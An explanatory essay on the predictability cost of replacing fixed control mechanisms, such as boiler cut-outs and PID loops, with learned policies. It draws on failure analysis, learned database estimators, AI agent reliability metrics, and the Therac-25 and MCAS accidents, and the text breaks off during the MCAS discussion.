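# The predictability cost of replacing fixed mechanisms with learned control

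## Fixed mechanisms, learned policies and how engineers judge their failures

Automatic control uses devices or programs to keep a machine within required limits without constant human operation. For most of its history, engineers fixed the behaviour of these devices in advance, as with a thermostat, a railway interlock or a switch that cuts the fuel at a certain pressure. They now sometimes replace them with programs trained on data. The trained programs often perform better on average, but they may also fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand, and engineers have to judge whether the better average makes up for that risk.

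### A boiler and its replacement controller

An ordinary steam boiler has both kinds of job. According to the National Board's *Operating Controls*, a guide for boiler inspectors, an operating control senses the steam pressure and cycles the burner to hold it steady. A separate high-limit control stops the burner only if the operating control fails. Wohlfarth's *Understanding boiler controls* gives the example of a low-pressure heating boiler with the operating control set at 2 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) and the high limit at 10, which leaves a margin of 5 before the relief valve opens at 15. Boilers with a variable burner also have a firing-rate control, which turns the flame up and down.

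The high-limit control stops the burner at 10 psig and does nothing else. Inspectors know a good deal about how it fails. The siphon, a looped pipe that keeps live steam off the device, may face the wrong way, so that heat moves the loop and trips a mercury switch at the wrong pressure. Someone may also have left jumper wires across a control that kept stopping the boiler. Under the National Board guide, inspectors compare the pressure gauge with the control's setting. Another test is to set the operating control above the high limit and see whether the burner stops. Many high-limit controls also need a manual reset, so someone has to go to the boiler after a trip. North Carolina Department of Labor's *High Limit Controls* (2005) makes manual reset compulsory in that state.

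Suppose the owner replaces the cut-out and the firing-rate control with one trained policy that reads the pressure, the weather and the time of day, sets the flame and shuts it off. The policy could raise steam ahead of the Monday morning load and burn less gas over a winter, which no single threshold can do. It could also shut the boiler down on a mild day for no reason anyone can find. Worse, it could keep the boiler firing when it should shut down, under a combination of readings that was absent from its training data and that no inspector thought to test, such as those from a drifting pressure sensor during a cold snap.

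Most industrial installations have been more cautious than this. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a report sponsored by the vendor, Yokogawa, describes a learned policy that has run a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, for more than four years. The policy took over the adjustment of two valves, which operators had changed about every 15 minutes, and cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. The plant's owner left well-performing conventional controllers in place and kept every alarm and interlock active. Yokogawa (2023) had announced the policy's formal adoption after a field test of almost a year. *DeepThermal* (2021) describes a learned policy in four Chinese coal-fired power stations that displays recommended combustion settings on a control-room screen for operators to use as a reference. A boiler owner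 who also removes the cut-out is taking a larger step than any of these plants did.

### Feedback and training

A feedback controller works from the gap between a setpoint, the value the operator wants, and the value a sensor measures. The most common design in industry is the PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative), whose output is

$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(s)\, ds + K_d\, \frac{de}{dt}$$

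where $e$ is the gap. The $K_p$ term responds to the gap as it stands, the $K_i$ term to the gap accumulated over time, and the $K_d$ term to how fast the gap is changing. If the pressure is half a psi low and $K_p$ is 40% of full fire per psi, the proportional term comes to 20% of full fire. An engineer tunes the three gains, often just once, when the plant starts up. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, put the popularity of PID down to its simplicity, robustness and low cost. It does less well where the plant changes over time, where loops interfere with each other, or where the same valve movement has different effects at different loads, since gains that suit one condition may not suit the next.

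Training starts from a very flexible formula, usually a neural network, and adjusts its parameters until the output scores well. In reinforcement learning, a common method for control, the program takes an action, receives a number (the reward) for what followed, and shifts its parameters towards actions that bring more reward. It repeats this many times, in a simulator or on recorded data. Engineers still write the reward, and a mistake there can produce a controller that scores well but works badly. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for controlling the chilled-water valves that cool hotel rooms. It deducts for temperatures more than 0.5 °C off target, with the full penalty at 2 °C, and for energy use above a threshold, abrupt valve movements and open valves. It gives no bonus for energy use below the threshold, because a closed valve would then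 earn reward while the rooms grew hot. The controller has so far run only in shadow, meaning that software logs its commands but nothing carries them out.

### The range between fixed and adaptive

These controllers differ in where their response to each input comes from and whether that response can change in service. A *fixed mechanism* is a device or program whose designers set its response to each input and which does not change in service. A *learned policy* is a rule for choosing actions from observations that is learned from data or by trial and error rather than being written by hand. It is *frozen* if its parameters do not change in service. An *adaptive controller* keeps adjusting its own parameters while it operates.

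Adaptive control is older than most machine learning. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the definition to 1957 and the early motive to autopilots, since one set of gains could not serve a fast aircraft at every speed and height. An early scheme, the MIT rule, put an outer loop around an ordinary feedback controller and changed a control parameter $\theta$ according to

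$$\dot{\theta} = -k\, e\, \nabla_\theta e$$

so that the parameter moved in whatever direction shrank the tracking error $e$. Researchers soon found that the rule could make a system unstable, especially when there was enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. The textbook by Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), *Adaptive Control*, describes the field as automatic adjustment in real time for processes whose dynamics are unknown or changing. Engineers still write the adjusting rule by hand, so a controller can be adaptive without containing anything like a neural network.

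| Example | Where the response comes from | Does it change in service? |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler pressure cut-out | Designers choose the threshold | No |
| PID loop | Designers choose the formula, engineers tune the gains | Only if someone retunes it |
| Optimised table | A computer calculates each entry from the designers' model and costs | No |
| Fixed rules with learned perception | Training produces the perception, designers write the rules | No, if frozen |
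| Frozen boiler policy | Training | No |
| Hotel valve controller of Ali and colleagues | Training, repeated nightly | Yes, when a new version passes its checks |
| Adaptive autopilot | Designers write the adjusting rule, flight data set the gains | Yes, continuously |

Some systems are hard to classify as fixed or learned. Engineers don't write the entries of an optimised table by hand, but the entries follow from an explicit model, and an engineer can look up any of them. A driverless car may brake according to a hand-written rule but rely on a trained network to detect the pedestrian. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) proposes another mixture, in which a learning program searches for good operating parameters and a simple PID controller applies them.

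Freezing a policy matters because a program that keeps learning may make different choices tomorrow from the ones it makes today, as Bragg and Habli (2018) warn in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* The nightly hotel controller is such a program. A frozen policy that involves no random choice gives the same output for the same input every time, as the cut-out does. Whether this makes it predictable depends on which of the word's several meanings one uses.

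### Faults, failures and the list

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from what is correct. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for years. On the boiler, the misplaced siphon is a fault, the mercury switch in the wrong position is an error, and the burner firing past 10 psig is a failure. They also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that does not properly describe the job. The hot hotel rooms would have been an example.

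A failure mode is a distinct way a system can depart from what people require of it. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a shutdown valve, which can fail to close, close too slowly, close when it should not, or leak when closed. Engineers call a mode dangerous if it disables the safety action and safe if it triggers that action needlessly, so a cut-out that trips at 6 psig has failed safely. A *foreseen failure* is one whose mode the designers had listed before it happened.

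Engineers also divide failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. Random hardware failures come from wear or physical breakdown, and engineers can estimate their rate from parts data. Systematic failures come from an error in design, specification or training, and recur whenever the same trigger occurs. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector that works perfectly but never detects smoke because it is in the wrong place. Manufacturers leave systematic failures out of their published rates, although Lundteigen expects these failures to contribute the most in practice. A learned policy's parameters do not wear out, so any failure they cause is systematic.

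A common-cause failure occurs when one fault makes many copies or channels fail together. Two shutdown valves in a row give little protection if both have the same undersized actuator. A thousand boilers running one policy can also fail together, as can a thousand cut-outs with switches from one bad batch.

The list of failure modes comes from hazard analysis. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In Bragg and Habli's example, the hazard is high-pressure gas in a canister, the accident is the canister bursting, and a stronger wall or a relief valve reduces the risk. Analysts ask what could go wrong, how often and with what consequences. In process plants, they often do this in a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a workshop where people who design, run and maintain the equipment work through it together. The analysis covers a stated operating domain, meaning the conditions, such as place,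 weather and load, in which the system is meant to work. A learned policy is also subject to distribution shift, a difference between the situations in its training data and those that arise in use. This can happen well inside the stated domain, for example if a boiler rated for any weather has a policy trained on two mild winters and then a harsh one comes.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It depends on predictions about how the system and its surroundings will behave, and it weakens if those predictions stop holding.

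### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the main general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety functions. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates, which *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) tabulates. The bands limit the probability of failure on demand for functions that act less than once a year on average, and the hourly failure rate for those that act more often or continuously.

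| Level | Failures on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose a high-limit control fails on one demand in 200, which is within SIL 2. If the operating control lets the pressure run away once a year, the pressure will pass the limit unchecked about once in 200 years. The level belongs to a particular function and not to a device or a whole system. It also governs how strictly engineers must design, check and document their work, because the calculated probability does not capture every type of failure. That second role matters for learned policies, whose own failures are all systematic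 and so have no parts data behind them. (The 2010 edition of the standard does not permit AI in safety functions at all.)

### The argument against replacement

Engineers have had a similar dispute before. Until the 1980s, simple relays carried the logic of industrial safety systems. When programmable controllers arrived, many professionals objected that relays were easier to understand and verify, and that a software fault could stay hidden until some particular operating condition triggered it. Industry found ways to use software anyway, and the first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998, as Lundteigen recounts. The argument about learned control has four premises:

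1. Fixed mechanisms fail rarely and in known ways.
2. Learned policies fail in ways nobody listed.
3. An unlisted failure costs more than a listed one.
4. Neither testing nor guarding removes that cost. (A guard is a simpler component that checks a controller's actions and overrides it or shuts it down near a stated limit.)

If all four hold, a lower average failure rate is not enough to justify the replacement.

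Some simple algebra helps to show how the premises fit together. Let $f$ be the number of failures a year, $u$ the share of them that nobody had listed, and $k$ the cost of an unlisted failure as a multiple of a listed one. The yearly cost, counted in listed failures, is then

$$f\,\bigl(1 + u(k-1)\bigr)$$

In a hypothetical fleet of boilers, fixed controls fail ten times a year, always in listed ways, for a total cost of 10. If an unlisted failure costs $k$ times as much as a listed one, a learned policy that fails five times a year, with half the failures unlisted, costs 7.5 when $k$ is 2 and 12.5 when $k$ is 4. The two break even at $k = 3$. The learned policy may still be the better choice, but the failure rate alone cannot establish this.

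The claim about fixed mechanisms would be false if their record showed that they fail often or that a large share of their failures are surprises. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point to accidents caused by interactions between components that each met their requirements as one source of surprises. If $u$ is as high for the old mechanism as for the new one, a lower failure rate is enough after all, provided unlisted failures are at least as harmful as listed ones.

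The claim about learned policies would be false if analysts could list a policy's failure modes before it enters service about as completely as they can list a cut-out's. The claim requires only that a larger share of a policy's failures be surprises than of a cut-out's, not that most of them are.

Whether unlisted failures are worse than listed ones depends partly on which effects are counted. The immediate damage may be no worse. A building gets just as cold whether its boiler shuts down for an unknown reason or a familiar one. But an unlisted failure may take longer to diagnose, and other copies of the system may fail in the same way before anyone has a remedy. The premise that unlisted failures are worse is false if these added effects are negligible and unlisted failures do no more direct harm than others.

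The premise would be false if enough testing could add nearly all the failure modes to the list, lowering $u$, or if a guard could cap the harm from the rest, lowering $k$. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks, and they put their main hope in guards. On the boiler, the obvious guard is the old cut-out, still set at 10 psig. An owner who keeps it may avoid the worst outcomes, but has replaced only the firing-rate control.

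## What makes a failure predictable

The word "predictable" covers at least five properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

### Five properties

A system is *repeatable* if the same input always gives the same output. The input includes everything that affects the output, both stored values and current readings. A PID loop may call for more flame now than it did an hour ago at the same pressure, because its integral term has added up the errors since then. The loop is still repeatable, since the same pressure with the same history gives the same flame.

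A system is *smooth* if similar inputs give similar outputs. To state this exactly, engineers choose a measure of distance $d$ between inputs and a constant $L$, and require that

$$|\pi(x) - \pi(x')| \le L\, d(x, x')$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, where $\pi(x)$ is the output for $x$. The boiler's high-limit control fails this test on purpose. It lets the burner fire at 9.9 psig and stops it at 10.1. The jump does no harm, because everyone knows where it is.

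Failures are *listable* if, before the system enters service, engineers can write a list of failure modes that covers nearly every later failure. An entry counts only if someone could use it to design a test, an inspection or a response, since an entry as vague as "gives the wrong output" would match everything.

Engineers *know the failure rate* of a system if they can say how often it fails per hour or per demand, within a stated margin of error and under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that calculating a rate requires a record of exposure, such as miles driven or hours worked, as well as a count of failures. For AI systems, there is often no agreed definition of failure. They add that old evidence may no longer hold once the model, its instructions or its tools change.

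A system gives *warning* if it or its operator can detect, early enough to act, a sign that failure has become much more likely than usual. A useful sign appears before nearly all failures and seldom appears when no failure follows. A warning lamp that is always on is useless because it is lit whether or not a failure is likely.

### Systems with only some of the properties

Suppose one fuse in 1,000 from a well-measured batch blows needlessly each year. The owner of 50,000 such fuses can expect about 50 of these failures a year, give or take seven, and can stock spares to match. The owner knows the failure mode and its rate, but nobody can predict which fuse will blow next or on what day.

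A frozen neural network gives exactly the same output for the same input, at least on hardware that always adds numbers in the same order. This may not hold on shared servers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why a language model's output can vary even with its randomness setting at zero. One is that computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how busy the server is.

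Knowing that a controller always responds the same way to the same input is not enough to list its failure modes. An inspector can separate a cut-out into siphon, switch and wiring and ask how each might fail, but a network's parameters don't divide into parts like that. The network may also have far too many possible inputs to test. A policy that reads 20 sensors at 100 levels each has $10^{40}$ possible inputs.

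The claim that learned policies fail in unlisted ways is much stronger for the triggers of failures than for their effects. The boiler policy has a short list of effects. It can fire when it should stop, stop when it should fire, or set the flame too high or too low. That list may be enough for a guard, but it leaves out the triggers, meaning the combinations of readings that cause each effect. Without those, an inspector does not know what to test, and an owner cannot tell whether next winter will bring more failures than the last one did.

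Short hand-written programs can have the same gap. One such program starts from a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Suppose the program stores the number in a memory cell that cannot hold anything above 9,000. From every starting number up to 26, it never goes above 160. From 27 it reaches 9,232 and fails, while from 28 it peaks at 52. Any programmer would list overflow as a possible failure, but few would guess that 27 triggers it without running the program.

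Running it on every starting number up to 1,000 takes a moment and gives a complete list of the triggers in that range. Whether engineers can list the triggers therefore depends a good deal on how many inputs they have to try. The triggers could be easier to list for a learned policy that reads a single pressure gauge than for a long hand-written program with dozens of inputs.

Advance warning of a failure doesn't always require a list of its triggers. In the same program, any odd number above 3,000 will overflow at the next step, so one extra line of code can stop the program in time, whatever the starting number. A stuck boiler cut-out switch, by contrast, may look just like a working one until the pressure rises or an inspector tests it.

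### Learned estimates in databases

Database researchers have compared learned programs with hand-designed ones in some detail. Suppose someone asks a database for all blue Fords registered in 2015. The database first chooses a plan for running the query, such as reading the whole table or using an index. The best plan depends on how many rows will match, so the database estimates that number, a step called *cardinality estimation*. A bad estimate does not change the answer, but it can make the query orders of magnitude slower.

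Ordinary database systems keep simple statistics on each column and often combine them as if the columns were independent. If 10% of a million cars are Fords and 2% are Fiestas, a system that assumes independence will estimate that 0.2%, or 2,000, are Ford Fiestas. The true number is 20,000, because every Fiesta is a Ford. Engineers know the cause of this error and can predict which kinds of query it will affect.

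Wang, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?*, compared five learned estimators with nine traditional ones, including those of three database systems. They used four real datasets of 49,000 to 11.6 million rows and ran 10,000 test queries on each. Their measure of accuracy was the q-error,

$$\text{q-error} = \frac{\max(\text{estimate},\ \text{actual})}{\min(\text{estimate},\ \text{actual})}$$

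which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 10 for the Fiestas. For each dataset they reported the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles and the worst case. The best learned estimator beat the best traditional one in 15 of these 16 comparisons, and its worst error was up to 14 times smaller.

Some estimates in the experiments were illogical. One query asked for rows in which a certain value lay between 320 and 800. Narrowing the range to 340–740 reduced the true row count but raised the estimate from LW-XGB, a learned estimator made of decision trees, by 60.8%.

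They then set out five rules that any estimator should obey. A stricter query should never get a higher estimate. If a query is split into two parts, the estimates for the parts should add up to the estimate for the whole. The same query should get the same estimate every time. The estimate should be the full row count for a query that covers the entire table, and zero for an impossible query, such as one for values that are at least 100 and at most 10. Four of the five learned estimators broke at least three of these rules, as the last column shows. The q-errors are for the largest dataset.

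| Estimator | Median q-error | 99th percentile | Worst | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL (traditional) | 1.19 | 3,255 | about 100,000 | Not tested |
| LW-XGB | 1.00 | 6.22 | about 30,000 | 4 |
| LW-NN | 1.16 | 22.1 | about 30,000 | 4 |
| MSCN | 1.02 | 25.0 | 351 | 4 |
| Naru | 1.01 | 1.35 | 16 | 3 |
| DeepDB | 1.02 | 5.88 | 5,086 | 0 |

Naru was the most accurate estimator overall, but it can give different estimates for the same query because it draws random samples each time. Wang and colleagues ran one query through it 2,000 times on an artificial table. The true count was 1,036, and the estimates ranged from 0 to 5,992.

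DeepDB broke none of the rules and was more accurate than the three database systems in all 16 comparisons. It combines simple histograms using only addition and multiplication, which keeps its estimates in order. So learning from data does not have to lead to illogical behaviour.

An estimator can obey all the rules and still do badly after a distribution shift, as DeepDB did. In further tests, the researchers added 20% more rows, in which the columns were far more strongly correlated than before, and gave each estimator a limited time to update. In one of these tests, on the largest dataset, DeepDB's errors were about 100 times those of a commercial database system.

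These results give some support to the premise that learned programs fail in unlisted ways. High average accuracy did not reveal the broken rules, which Wang and colleagues found while testing something else. They warn that a developer who sees a large error may be unable to tell an ordinary bad estimate from a bug. However, one study was enough to turn these unexpected failures into a list that anyone can test against. Some of the faults are also easy to fix. For example, a simple check can return zero for an impossible query.

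Later researchers tried to build in the missing logic. *Adding Domain Knowledge to Query-Driven Learned Databases* (2023) reports that MSCN also broke a rule about combining tables that the earliest cost-based optimisers had followed. If every order belongs to one customer, matching orders to customers cannot produce more rows than there are orders, but many of MSCN's estimates exceeded that limit. *MonoM* (2025) returns to the five rules and focuses on the one that the narrowed query broke. *TiCard* (2025) is more cautious. It keeps the database's own estimator, learns only corrections to it, and can fall back on the original. Its tests measure the accuracy of the estimates but not the speed of the queries. *SWatcher+* (2026) still treats how to deploy learned estimators on changing data as a research topic.

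### The reliability of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues applied ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service requests from the τ-bench benchmark. The researchers divided reliability into four dimensions, most of which roughly correspond to one of the five properties.

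| Dimension | What they measured | Nearest property |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Repeatability |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survived tool faults, format changes and reworded instructions | Smoothness |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its success | Warning |
| Safety | How often the agent broke set rules, and how serious the breaches were | None |

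Their "predictability" is therefore only the last of the five properties. Elsewhere they describe it more broadly, as having well-characterised failure modes, and cite nuclear analysts who model thousands of such modes. None of their twelve metrics measures this for agents, and they note that nobody has yet classified the ways agents fail. They also explain why an ordinary failure rate is hard to obtain. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what to count as a failure, and the range of tasks it may meet has no fixed limits.

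To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100. With $c_i$ as that confidence written as a fraction, and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score over $T$ tasks is

$$1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

This warning comes rather late. A low number may stop a doubtful answer from being sent, but it cannot stop a refund the agent has already paid.

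The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. Across the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Princeton's companion pages *Claude 3 Haiku* and *Agent* give the τ-bench scores of an early model and a recent one.

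| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has lagged well behind capability. On τ-bench, the size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and was already near its ceiling, so that third could hardly rise. The consistency score also favours weak models, because an agent that fails a task in all five runs counts as perfectly consistent. A single task scores $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, so four successes in five score only 0.36. Between the two models, the failure rate fell by a factor of about four, and unreliability, measured as the shortfall from a perfect reliability score, fell by a factor of nearly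 three.

The lag is much clearer on GAIA, where Princeton's *Benchmark* reports a reliability of 0.82 for an agent with 25.7% accuracy and 0.79 for GPT-5.5, which had 62.8% accuracy. GPT-5.5 was much more accurate but varied more from run to run.

Recent models have become better at estimating how often they fail, but some are still poor at identifying which tasks they failed, and a high predictability score doesn't rule this out. The most accurate agent in the tracker, which succeeded 80% of the time, scored 0.81. It would have scored about 0.84 by answering "80%" after every task, which would not distinguish any task from another. A separate metric gives the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. On that metric this agent scored 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5, and the highest score by any agent was 0.75.

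In *New Paper*, their own plain-language summary, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that for high-stakes work without human review, how an agent fails would stop mattering only if its accuracy reached somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that.

### Which properties the argument needs

The argument against replacement depends most on whether engineers can list the failure modes. Its premises about fixed mechanisms and learned policies both concern this list, and $u$ is the share of failures missing from it.

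Knowing the failure rate only partly substitutes for knowing the triggers. With a large enough fleet, an owner who knows $f$, the number of failures a year, could budget for them as the owner of the fuses does. But the rate holds only for conditions like those in which it was measured. Engineers who know the triggers can tell which changes in conditions matter. A cold snap makes jumper wires on a cut-out more dangerous only to the extent that the cut-out is needed more often. A boiler policy trained on mild winters, however, may fail at a different rate in a harsh one, and engineers could not tell this from its record so far.

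The argument does not depend on smoothness, since the cut-out's response is not smooth. Smoothness does make testing more informative, because a test at one pressure then helps predict behavior at nearby pressures. Repeatability matters mainly after a failure. Engineers can reproduce a repeatable failure and look for its cause, but every copy of the policy will also repeat it.

Warning matters almost as much as the list, because it can lower $k$, the cost of an unlisted failure as a multiple of the cost of a listed one. In the hypothetical boiler fleet, the learned policy costs 12.5 a year when $k$ is 4, and the fixed controls cost 10. If a warning lets operators step in before a fraction $w$ of the unlisted failures, so that these cost no more than listed ones, the average multiple falls to $4 - 3w$ and the policy breaks even when $w$ is one third. If the warning catches 60% of unlisted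 failures, the yearly cost drops to 8, which leaves room for two false alarms a year across the fleet if each costs as much as a listed failure. The most accurate agent's confidence separated failures from successes only weakly. A signal that weak could catch a third of the failures only by also flagging nearly a third of the successes, and a fleet that runs all winter would use up its two false alarms almost at once.

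## Whether fixed mechanisms fail rarely and in known ways

The premise that fixed mechanisms fail rarely, and in ways someone has already identified, combines two claims, and a mechanism can satisfy one without the other. A device may fail fairly often in ways everyone knows, or a program may run for years before it fails in a way nobody anticipated.

### A failure table for a pressure cut-out

A boiler's high-limit control is close to the best case for the premise that fixed mechanisms fail rarely and in known ways, because it takes one reading and has only two states and a few parts. The table lists how a control set at 10 psig could fail, what the burner would then do and how an inspector would detect the failure. The rates are hypothetical.

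| Failure mode | Effect | Type | Failures per 1,000 years of service | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts weld shut | Burner fires past the limit | Dangerous | 3 | Pressure test |
| Scale blocks the siphon | Switch does not sense the rise | Dangerous | 4 | Pressure test |
| Setting drifts up | Burner stops late | Dangerous | 3 | Pressure test |
| Setting drifts down | Burner stops early | Safe | 5 | Needless trips |
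| Wire breaks or contacts stick open | Burner will not fire | Safe | 15 | Cold building |
| Someone leaves a jumper wire in place | Burner fires past the limit | Dangerous | No parts data | Pressure test or a look inside |

The safe failures come to light by themselves. The dangerous ones stay hidden until the pressure runs away or somebody tests the device, so the time between tests matters as much as the failure rate. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous failures and $\tau$ the time between tests, and suppose that every test finds all of them and that repairs follow at once. At a time $t$ after a test, the chance that the device has already failed is about $\lambda t$, as long as that number is small. The average over the whole interval is the average probability of failure on demand:

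$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} \lambda t\, dt = \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

The dangerous failures with known rates add up to 10 per 1,000 years. The cut-out fails on one in 200 demands if it is tested yearly, and would fail on one in 2,400 if it were tested monthly. If a plant's own records show a higher failure rate than the parts data did, its engineers can test more often or replace the equipment. Lundteigen treats this follow-up as part of maintaining a running system's safety level.

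The result depends on how thorough the test is. Suppose the inspector checks that the contacts open but never raises the pressure, and nobody clears the siphon for 20 years. The risk of a blocked siphon then adds an average of 0.04 to the probability of failure on demand, and the cut-out fails on about one demand in 23.

Adding a second cut-out also helps less if one fault can disable both. If the two failed independently, both would be out of action on about one demand in 30,000. But if one dangerous failure in ten disables both, perhaps because they share a siphon, the pair fails on about one demand in 2,000. Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, says that however well people build duplicated equipment, they cannot justify claiming a failure rate lower than about one in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, because human errors in design, manufacture and operation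 affect all the copies. He applies this limit to conventional electronics as well as to computers.

So the cut-out is much better evidence that fixed mechanisms fail in known ways than that they fail rarely. One failure in 200 demands is good enough for a device that has to act about once a year, but it isn't impressive. The list of failure modes is more impressive, though it has no rate for the jumper wire.

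### The Therac-25

Hand-written computer programs are fixed mechanisms too. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that could treat shallow tumours with electrons or deeper ones with X-rays. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to keep the machine in a safe state. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and used software for much of their work. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the eleven machines AECL installed gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

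AECL had analysed the machine's safety in 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the faults that could cause it. The analysts estimated random hardware failures but counted systematic failures as zero, leaving out any remaining programming errors on the ground that testing had reduced them. They also noted that software does not wear out. They gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion, with no justification.

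The best-understood accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. Both times the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the patient needed electrons, and went back to correct the entry. The fault worked as follows:

1. When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, the program marked data entry as complete. The mark meant only that the cursor had been there, not that it had stayed.
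2. The program looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. It checked for corrections only during the first of several short delays in those 8 seconds, because a routine cleared the relevant flag too early.
4. The operator changed the mode to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen before the 8 seconds were up. The screen showed the correction, and a separate part of the program turned the equipment in front of the beam to match it.
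5. The beam settings stayed at their X-ray values, and nothing in the program compared them with the position of the equipment.

In March the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested an underdose. The operator was used to harmless stops and pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The patient died five months later. AECL's engineers spent a day on the machine without reproducing the fault, and the hospital put it back into service. The patient who was overdosed in April died within three weeks. With some practice, the hospital's physicist and the operator then reproduced the fault and found that it appeared only if they typed fast enough.

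Nobody would have listed typing speed as a possible trigger for the Therac-25's overdoses, but the effect, too much beam, was easy to foresee. The older Therac-20 shows the value of guarding against that effect. It had the same bug, but its protective circuits did not let the beam turn on. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when new students were practising, and the physicist Frank Borger eventually traced this to the way they edited entries. The same error killed two people on the Therac-25 and was only a nuisance on the Therac-20, though the machines differed in other respects, so this is not a clean experiment.

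The causes of the remaining accidents are less clear. AECL blamed a faulty microswitch for one in Hamilton, Ontario, changed the design, and wrote to its customers that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns three months later, the staff did not suspect an overdose, partly because of that letter. Investigators could not reproduce the conditions behind the last accident, also in Yakima. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any single bug and give more weight to poor software engineering and a design that relied on software for safety.

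### MCAS

The Therac-25's program was large, badly documented and written by one programmer, which a defender of the premise could blame for its failures. But Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had a much narrower job, and it was deterministic and simple enough for an engineer to explain in a minute. When a sensor on the 737 MAX showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees to bring the nose down.

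The US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) states that Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and that Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both crashes killed everyone on board. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports 189 deaths on the Lion Air flight.

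KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, lists nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes one of them, that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. A false reading from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down when it should have done nothing. FAA (2022) adds that MCAS could repeat the command after resetting itself. It also lists how far MCAS could move the stabiliser and how crews recognised and responded to the problem.

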